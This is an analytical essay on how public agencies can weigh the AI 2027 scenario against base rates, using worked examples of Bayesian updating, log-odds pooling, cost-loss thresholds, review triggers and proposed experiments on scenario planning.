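In a tabletop exercise, people make decisions instead of reading about someone else's. Apart from the games behind *AI 2027*, the best-known example for advanced AI is Intelligence Rising, in which players represent competing governments and companies. In 2024 its facilitators published lessons from 43 games run over four years. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the direction of a game. The facilitators concluded that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial.

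These lessons are plausible, but the games are weak evidence for them. The organisers write the rules, choose the starting point and interpret what happens, all without a control group. If the rules give most of the reward to whoever finishes first, players will race, and the result will mainly reflect the rules. The organisers could check this by randomly varying the reward for second place. The finding would be more informative if players still raced when second place was worth nearly as much as first.

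It is also unclear what players do afterwards. Someone can leave an exciting four-hour game convinced that they have learned a lot and still go back to the same work. To test whether playing changes decisions, organisers could recruit more people than they have places for, choose the players at random, and six months later compare their decisions with those of the people who weren't chosen.

A tabletop exercise can uncover a gap in a plan without a control group. Suppose an official playing the head of a security agency tries to order a company to shut down a dangerous model, and nobody in the room knows whether the agency has that power. A lawyer can look up the answer the next day. If the agency lacks the power, the exercise has uncovered a real problem, even if the rest of the game was unrealistic.

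### AI 2027 in Washington

*AI 2027* has reached people in power. Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified on 30 September 2026 to a Senate subcommittee whose responsibilities include disaster management. By then the group had published Plan A and, in August, tentative proposals for regulating AI within the United States.

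Few forecasts get this much attention, but neither event is a change in policy. In the same interview, Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* faces the same dilemma. But politicians in Washington worried about China's progress in AI long before April 2025, so his answer isn't evidence that the scenario influenced him.

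The testimony is equally hard to interpret. Senators may have invited Kokotajlo because of *AI 2027*, because he used to work at OpenAI, or because AI had advanced so much that they wanted to hear from anyone who had predicted it. They may also have agreed with him already.

A plan that officials changed after reading the scenario, with a record of why, would be better evidence of influence. For example, an agency might draft a budget with no money for protecting model weights, hold a meeting about the theft in *AI 2027*, and then add €10 million. Even then, it would matter whether similar agencies that never discussed the scenario also added the money.

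### Why officials neglect probabilities

Sarma and colleagues write that decision makers have historically underused probabilistic forecasts too, partly because a forecast seldom indicates how a decision would affect the outcome. An official who learns that there is a 20% chance of a serious theft of model weights still doesn't know whether a security programme would reduce it to 5% or 19%. If the theft would cost €200 million, the programme would be worth €30 million in the first case and €2 million in the second.

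*AI 2027* connects a decision to its consequences, because the committee's choice leads to one of two endings. This may be one reason politicians find a story easier to use than a number. But those consequences are imagined, and a reader can easily forget that.

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how likely a theft is if the government adopts the programme and how likely if it doesn't. This is a clear improvement, but the answers can be subtly misleading. Suppose the programme always halves the risk, and there is an even chance that spies are currently very active.

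| | Chance of theft without the programme | Chance of theft with it | Chance that the government adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies very active | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Spies less active | 10% | 5% | 20% |

An accurate forecaster would give a 17% chance of theft if the government adopts the programme and 16% if it doesn't. The programme looks slightly harmful only because the government is more likely to adopt it when the danger is high. Officials can avoid this distortion by asking how likely theft would be if the government decided by tossing a coin. The chances would then be 12.5% with the programme and 25% without it.

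Some forecasts are neglected for reasons unrelated to the forecasts themselves. Sarma and colleagues say that planning based on forecasts rarely develops through ad hoc efforts and will probably need coordination from senior officials. They also point out that two people who accept the same forecast may choose differently because their values, budgets or tolerance for risk differ. An official who doesn't act on a forecast for one of these reasons hasn't necessarily ignored it.

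### Forecasts that affect what they predict

A forecast that influences people can change its own chance of coming true. Moore's law is the classic example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. The industry came to treat the prediction as a target. Each company expected its suppliers and rivals to keep to the schedule and planned its own research to match, and for years the industry published shared roadmaps. The prediction helped make itself true, but only because the technology allowed it; a target of tenfold growth every year would have failed however many companies adopted it.

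If Saffron Huang is right that *AI 2027* makes frightening outcomes seem unavoidable, the scenario may make a disaster more likely. It would most plausibly do so through the race between the US and China, because each government can see the other preparing and speed up in response.

The slowdown ending and Plan A are reasonable replies to the charge of fatalism. They are less convincing as replies to the concern that the forecast could encourage a race with China, because a reader in government may remember the Chinese spies and forget the authors' advice. Keeping the forecast private would also have had a drawback, because people can't prevent a danger they haven't been told about.

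A simple model with invented numbers shows how the direction of the effect matters. Suppose the chance of a reckless race rises with the chance that leaders expect:

actual chance = 10% + 0.6 × (published forecast).

A forecast of 50% leads to an actual chance of 40%, while a forecast of 25% leads to an actual chance of 25%. Only the 25% forecast remains accurate after people react to it. The 50% forecast is less accurate, and it is more dangerous because it makes the actual chance 15 percentage points higher than the 25% forecast does.

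For the theft of a model, a warning should reduce the risk. Suppose that

actual chance = 45% − 0.5 × (published forecast).

Now the accurate forecast is 30%. Publishing 60% would cut the risk to 15%, so a forecaster who cares more about preventing thefts than about being right has an incentive to exaggerate. This would work only until officials noticed and stopped listening.

Nobody knows how much *AI 2027* has changed decisions, or whether it encourages racing or caution overall. It could do both, by persuading one official to protect model weights and another to abandon a safety rule that might slow American companies down.

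Self-defeating forecasts are also harder to score. If nobody steals a leading model's weights in 2027, the scenario may have been wrong about the danger, or companies may have taken the warning seriously. Records of attempted thefts would help to distinguish these explanations. If spies tried repeatedly and new defences stopped them, the warning was good even though the predicted theft did not happen.

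### If 2027 passes without superintelligence

The title of *AI 2027* helped it attract attention. But if superintelligence hasn't arrived by January 2028, many people will say the scenario was wrong, and some will conclude that they can ignore other warnings about AI as well.

How much trust the authors would deserve to lose depends on what they predicted. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that the authors understand AI well. If they do, superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and if they don't, it has a 2% chance. When the year ends without it, the reader's trust should fall from 50% to

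(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 42%.

Suppose another reader knows only the title and thinks AI 2027 gave superintelligence a 90% chance by that date. This reader's trust would fall to 9%. Most of that loss would come from misunderstanding the forecast, so keeping a date because it was "annoying to change" may have done more harm than the saved effort was worth.

The loss of credibility would also come at a bad time. If superintelligence arrived in 2029, the authors would look perceptive again, but officials might have ignored them in 2028, when there was still time to prepare. People would also unfairly discount some warnings, such as those about poor security at AI companies, which is a problem whether or not the date was right.

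The authors can limit the damage before 2027. They have published their probabilities and revised them in both directions, but few people who know the title will have read the updates. Officials and journalists would more easily remember a short statement of the chance the authors give to superintelligence by the end of 2027, and of what they would conclude if it didn't arrive. Any official who cites the scenario to justify spending could likewise write down which parts of the case depend on the date.

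### A test on real plans

Researchers would need a stronger experiment than any described above to show that a single scenario improved a real plan. Derbyshire and colleagues say the best studies would choose participants at random from the people who make such plans, then assign them at random to use scenarios or not. They don't think any experiment on scenario planning has done both. One obstacle is that managers in the same organisation talk to each other, so those without the scenario would soon hear about it.

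Researchers could avoid this by assigning whole organisations. Suppose they recruited public agencies that each had to write a plan for a serious AI incident. All the agencies would receive the same evidence and probabilities, and a random half would also receive one detailed scenario. Experts who didn't know which agencies had received the scenario would then test every plan in simulated crises. Some crises would resemble the scenario and others would be quite different, such as an accident at a small company or a long period in which AI stopped improving.

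If scores out of 100 typically varied by 20 points between agencies, an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 10 points would take

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 10)² = 63 agencies in each group.

The study would need many agencies, but local governments, hospitals and electricity companies all write emergency plans, so researchers wouldn't have to rely on national ministries. A third group, given several scenarios, would show whether a single scenario is worse than a varied set.

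The researchers should report results separately for crises that resemble the scenario and crises that don't. Suppose the agencies with the scenario scored 12 points higher in the first kind and 5 points lower in the second. The scenario would then have improved their plans on average only if more than 5/17, or 29%, of the crises they would really face resembled it. An experiment that tested the plans only against events like those in *AI 2027* would miss the 5-point loss and overstate the scenario's benefit.

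A year later, the researchers should check which agencies have hired the staff, bought the equipment and practised the procedures in their plans. An excellent plan that an agency never carries out is no better than an official agreeing with *AI 2027* but leaving the budget unchanged.

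## How to weigh a scenario against a base rate

Suppose that in December 2026 a government agency responsible for protecting public services has read *AI 2027* and must decide what to prepare for by the end of 2028. It can follow six steps to turn the scenario into a few probabilities and then use those to make decisions. Figures below without a named source are invented.

### Step one: reduce the story to claims

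The agency lists the claims that would change its budget if they were true, and gives each the same deadline, the end of 2028:

- someone steals the weights of a leading company's model
- AI takes over AI research and produces AI more competent than any human expert (the "explosion" claim)
- a publicly available model gives substantial help to someone building a biological weapon

The agency leaves out details that wouldn't affect its spending, such as the story's 10,000-person protest in Washington.

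The agency can check some claims without a forecast. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's security in early 2026 can stop only low-priority attacks by capable hackers. The agency can ask real companies which attackers they could stop today, and will probably learn more about the risk of theft from their answers than from rereading the scenario.

### Step two: estimate each claim from outside

Next, the agency writes down a probability for each claim based on comparable cases. If possible, staff who haven't read *AI 2027* should do this, and anyone who has read it should do it before rereading. Kahneman and Tversky warn in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) that people who start from a plan and add a margin for delays usually stay too close to the plan. If the agency starts from the scenario's dates, it will probably stay too close to them too.

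They illustrate the choice of a reference class with a publisher predicting a book's sales. The class of all novels has plenty of data but is too varied. Books by the same author are closer comparisons, but there are few of them, and the new book may sell far more or less than any of them did. Books on the same topic may be the best compromise. For the theft claim, a similar compromise would be attempts by foreign spies to steal closely guarded technology from companies. If 15% of such secrets are stolen each year, the chance of theft over two years is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%.

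Sometimes no suitable reference class exists. To predict England's share of the world market for urban transport systems in 2000, Kahneman and Tversky suggested first estimating England's share across many advanced technologies, then asking how transport would compare. They accepted that for some questions, such as when researchers would find a cure for leukaemia, forecasters have little to go on except the details of the case. The explosion claim is close to being such a question. The agency uses 20% for it, roughly Erdil's estimate, because he argues largely from how growth has slowed in other industries.

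### Step three: ask what the story adds

The agency now rereads *AI 2027* and finds it persuasive. To decide how much this should change the 20%, it asks how likely it is that someone could have written such a persuasive story if the explosion claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Suppose the answers are 0.9 and 0.7. The second figure is high because talented writers with good advisers can make many false predictions sound convincing. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

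(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 24%.

To raise a claim's probability from 20% to 50%, a scenario would have to be four times as likely to exist if the claim were true as if it were false. A second scenario by people who share the same assumptions would add even less than the first, because the two are not independent.

Failing to write a persuasive story would be stronger evidence. Using the same figures, the chance of failure is 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, so a failed attempt would lower the probability of the claim from 20% to 8%. The agency could therefore learn more by asking its own experts to write a plausible path to the explosion, and seeing where they get stuck, than by reading someone else's.

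A story can justify a larger change if it reveals a mechanism that the agency had overlooked. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence believes it may be able to steal OpenBrain's weights only once, since the company would then improve its security. China's leaders therefore consider waiting for a better model. The agency's 28% assumed the same risk every year. If spies really are waiting, the risk might be 15% in 2027 and 30% in 2028, and the chance of a theft by the end of 2028 would be

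1 − (0.85 × 0.7) = 40%.

The agency should check this with people who study espionage before changing its estimate. The leaders in the story also worry that OpenBrain's security will improve while they wait, which is a reason to steal early. If the agency had already allowed for waiting in step two, it would have no reason to raise the estimate again because of the story.

### Step four: combine the estimates

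The agency also has estimates from people who have studied the details, and these may differ greatly from the outside ones. Kahneman and Tversky's procedure for combining the two has five parts. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds its average and spread, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how well such estimates predict outcomes, and moves the estimate towards the class average accordingly:

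corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average).

Here r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are useless, in which case the forecaster should use the class average. If no records exist to calculate r, the forecaster can estimate how often they would correctly pick the higher of two cases, double that share and subtract 1. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. The editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell more 80% of the time, so r is about 0.6 and the corrected estimate is 8,800.

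The agency can use this to plan a backup computing centre that would keep public services running in a crisis. The project team expects to finish in 12 months. Similar projects took 30 months on average, and 90% of them took between 12 and 48. If the team can tell which of two projects will finish first 70% of the time, r is 0.4, and the corrected estimate is

30 + 0.4 × (12 − 30) = 23 months.

That is just before the end of 2028, 25 months away. But under standard statistical assumptions, the team's knowledge narrows the range by only about 8%, multiplying its width by √(1 − 0.4²). The centre therefore still has about a 40% chance of being late.

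This procedure almost never predicts anything exceptional, and an expert might object to it for that reason. Kahneman and Tversky agree that it has this limitation, but reply that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others as exceptional. The objection is serious for AI because an intelligence explosion would be about as exceptional as an event can be. The agency can partly answer the objection by preparing for events it doesn't expect, as step five explains. Kahneman and Tversky also said that nobody had systematically tested their procedure.

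Their formula is for quantities such as sales and months. To combine probabilities, forecasters often average the log-odds, a method called logarithmic pooling that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and log-odds are the logarithm of that. For the explosion claim, the agency has the outside estimate of 20% and an inside estimate of 50%, slightly below Kokotajlo's. The odds are 0.25 and 1, and with equal weights the pooled odds are

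√(0.25 × 1) = 0.5,

which is a probability of 33%. The agency should pool the original 20%, not the 24% from step three, because Kokotajlo's estimate already reflects the arguments in his own story.

| Weight on the inside estimate | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 25% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 41% |

A scenario's weight should depend on how well the reference class fits and how accurate similar inside estimates have been. The agency could borrow Kahneman and Tversky's test and ask how often AI forecasters can tell which of two milestones will come first. If they are right 75% of the time, doubling 0.75 and subtracting 1 gives 0.5, or equal weights for the scenario and the base rate. This is only a rough guide, because the formula doesn't strictly apply to the probability of a single event.

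### When pooling misleads

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right way to combine two probabilities depends on where they came from. For example, averaging the log-odds is correct if both forecasters are repeating the same evidence, or if both are overconfident, with log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies.

If two forecasters have independent evidence, the combined probability can be higher than either estimate. Suppose two teams both start from 20%, and each finds independent evidence that raises its estimate to 40%. Averaging their estimates gives 40%, but the correct answer is 64%. When Tammet and colleagues simulated forecasters who shared only some of their evidence, no single weighting of the log-odds removed the error.

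Pooling can also count the base rate twice. If Kokotajlo started from the same 20% and judged the additional evidence correctly, the agency should accept his 50%. Lowering it to 33% makes sense only if the agency suspects he overrated the evidence or neglected the base rate.

If the agency is unsure which of two models is right, it should average the probabilities they give. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If Kokotajlo's model gives 50%, Erdil's gives 20%, and each is equally likely to be right, the combined probability is 35%.

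The difference between 33% and 35% hardly matters, but the two methods differ more when one estimate is extreme. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.1% is 10%, while the average in log-odds is 1.6%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that one unreliable person can therefore pull the result close to zero. A commenter gives the opposite example. If nine people correctly give a lottery ticket a one in 100 million chance of winning and the tenth says one in ten, the ordinary average is about 1%, which makes the ticket look worth buying. Other commenters report that averaging log-odds has usually worked better on real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

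The post also points out that probabilities pooled by log-odds may not add up to 100%. Suppose three experts each assign 50% to a different one of three futures and 25% to each of the others. Pooling gives each future about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.4%. The agency can rescale the figures, but the post considers this a drawback because the probability of one future then depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

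### Step five: compare the cost with the loss

An event doesn't have to be likely to be worth preparing for. Weather forecasters have studied this problem since at least 1922, according to *Predictability and economic value*. Suppose a measure costs C and would avert a loss of L if the event happened. If the probability is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so the measure pays when

p > C ÷ L.

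Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, and so is worth taking when the chance of bad weather is above 10%. The agency applies the same rule to three measures against the explosion.

| Measure | Cost | Loss averted | Pays above | Average gain at 20% | Average gain at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency team in contact with AI companies | €10m | €100m | 10% | €10m | €40m |
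| Backup computing centre | €50m | €150m | 33% | −€20m | €25m |
| Cancelling every project due after 2028 | €200m | €300m | 67% | −€140m | −€50m |

The agency should set up the emergency team and keep its long-term projects whether the chance is 20% or 50%. Only the decision about the computing centre depends on which estimate it uses, and the pooled estimate of 33% is exactly at the threshold, so the agency can't use it to decide.

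The agency should therefore focus its research on the computing centre decision. Suppose it thinks 20% and 50% are equally likely to be the better estimate. If it builds the centre without finding out which is better, it gains €2.5 million on average. If it could find out first, it would build only in the 50% case and gain €12.5 million on average. Research that settled the question would be worth up to €10 million for this decision and nothing for the other two.

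The decision depends on L as well as on the probability. L is the loss that a measure would actually avert, and a centre that isn't ready in time averts nothing. If the centre has a 40% chance of being late, the average loss averted falls from €150 million to €90 million, and the threshold rises to 56%. Even someone who accepts the 50% estimate should then reject the plan. The agency may gain more by designing a smaller centre that it can finish within a year than by arguing about AI timelines.

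### Step six: set triggers and dates

Suppose the agency finds a smaller design that takes a year and has the same 1 to 3 ratio of cost to loss. It can then wait until the end of 2027 before committing, though it will have no backup in the meantime. It sets a review for 30 June 2027 and will hold it earlier if it finds evidence that a leading company's algorithms are improving five times as fast as before, while its computing power for experiments has only doubled. Like RAND, it uses this trigger to force a review, not a particular response.

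The agency should also write down in advance how the trigger would change its estimate. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, gives the example of two people, one who puts the risk of human extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, the first would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. The second would raise theirs only to 10.2%, because they had expected something of the kind.

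The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. If the attack has a 1% chance of happening and the risk after it would be one in a thousand, the risk today must be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. That is ten times the sceptic's estimate. People can easily make this mistake when they imagine how alarmed they would be after an event but don't check what that implies about their current estimate.

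The agency can do the same check. It currently gives the explosion a 33% chance. Suppose it thinks the trigger has a 30% chance of occurring by the end of June, and that this would raise its estimate to 70%. The two possible later estimates must average out to today's:

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × (estimate without the trigger) = 33%.

If June passes without the trigger, the agency must lower its estimate to about 17%, which is too low to justify building the smaller centre. Setting a date matters because without one, people probably won't notice that the trigger hasn't occurred.

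### The danger of invented numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Officials and experts can also interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, surprised experts by considering herself an optimist for putting the risk of catastrophe at 15%.

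The procedure reduces this danger because the agency only has to judge whether a probability is above or below a threshold. If it widens its range from 20–50% to 12–60%, its decisions about the emergency team and the cancelled projects stay the same. It should also vary the costs and losses, since these may be no more reliable than the probabilities. If the emergency team would avert only €40 million in losses, its threshold rises from 10% to 25%, and the decision is no longer clear. The agency should then publish the range and the threshold, not just a single probability.

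Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check within a few years. A theft of model weights or a sharp acceleration in research is closer to such a milestone than to extinction, so their criticism applies less to the agency's claims. But they argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of estimates it can't justify to them. This seems right. An agency may spend part of its own budget on a well-informed guess, but it would need much better evidence to ban people from releasing open models.

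### Losses so large that they swamp everything

If the possible loss is large enough, the cost-loss rule can justify almost any spending. Suppose the agency values preventing a global catastrophe at €100 trillion. A €50 million measure that was certain to prevent it would be worth the cost if the chance of catastrophe were above one in two million. Nobody can tell a risk of one in two million from one in two billion, so anyone with a frightening scenario could use the rule to justify the spending. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

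Part of the answer is to count only the loss the measure would avert. If it would remove a thousandth of the risk, the threshold rises to one in 2,000. The agency should also require evidence that a measure would reduce the risk at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that forecasts this unreliable can't support that conclusion either. When the direction of an effect is this uncertain, multiplying the effect by an enormous loss gives no useful guidance.

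This doesn't solve the problem completely, because the rule would still justify spending vast sums on a measure with a small but real chance of preventing a catastrophe. The agency can cap its spending on such risks and compare the measure with others, such as preparing for pandemics, that might save more lives for the same money. The cap is a political choice and can't be derived from the rule. But the problem arises mainly with tiny probabilities, and a planner who puts the explosion at 20% can't dismiss it as a Pascal's wager.

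### People who want different things

Two officials can agree that the explosion has a 33% chance and still disagree about the computing centre. The rule treats a euro spent as equal to a euro saved. But an agency that couldn't recover from a €150 million loss might sensibly pay more than the average loss to avoid it, as people do when they insure their homes. Another official might think the money would do more good in hospitals. Some harms, such as lost privacy, have no obvious price, and the people who pay for a measure may not be the ones it protects.

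No calculation can settle these disagreements, but the agency can separate them from disagreements about AI. Each official can state their estimate of the probability and the threshold above which they would act. If two officials both estimate 33%, but one would act above 25% and the other only above 50%, more research on AI timelines is unlikely to make them agree. Analysts should give their best estimate of the probability without adjusting it to get the decision they prefer, and elected ministers should choose the threshold and defend it in public.
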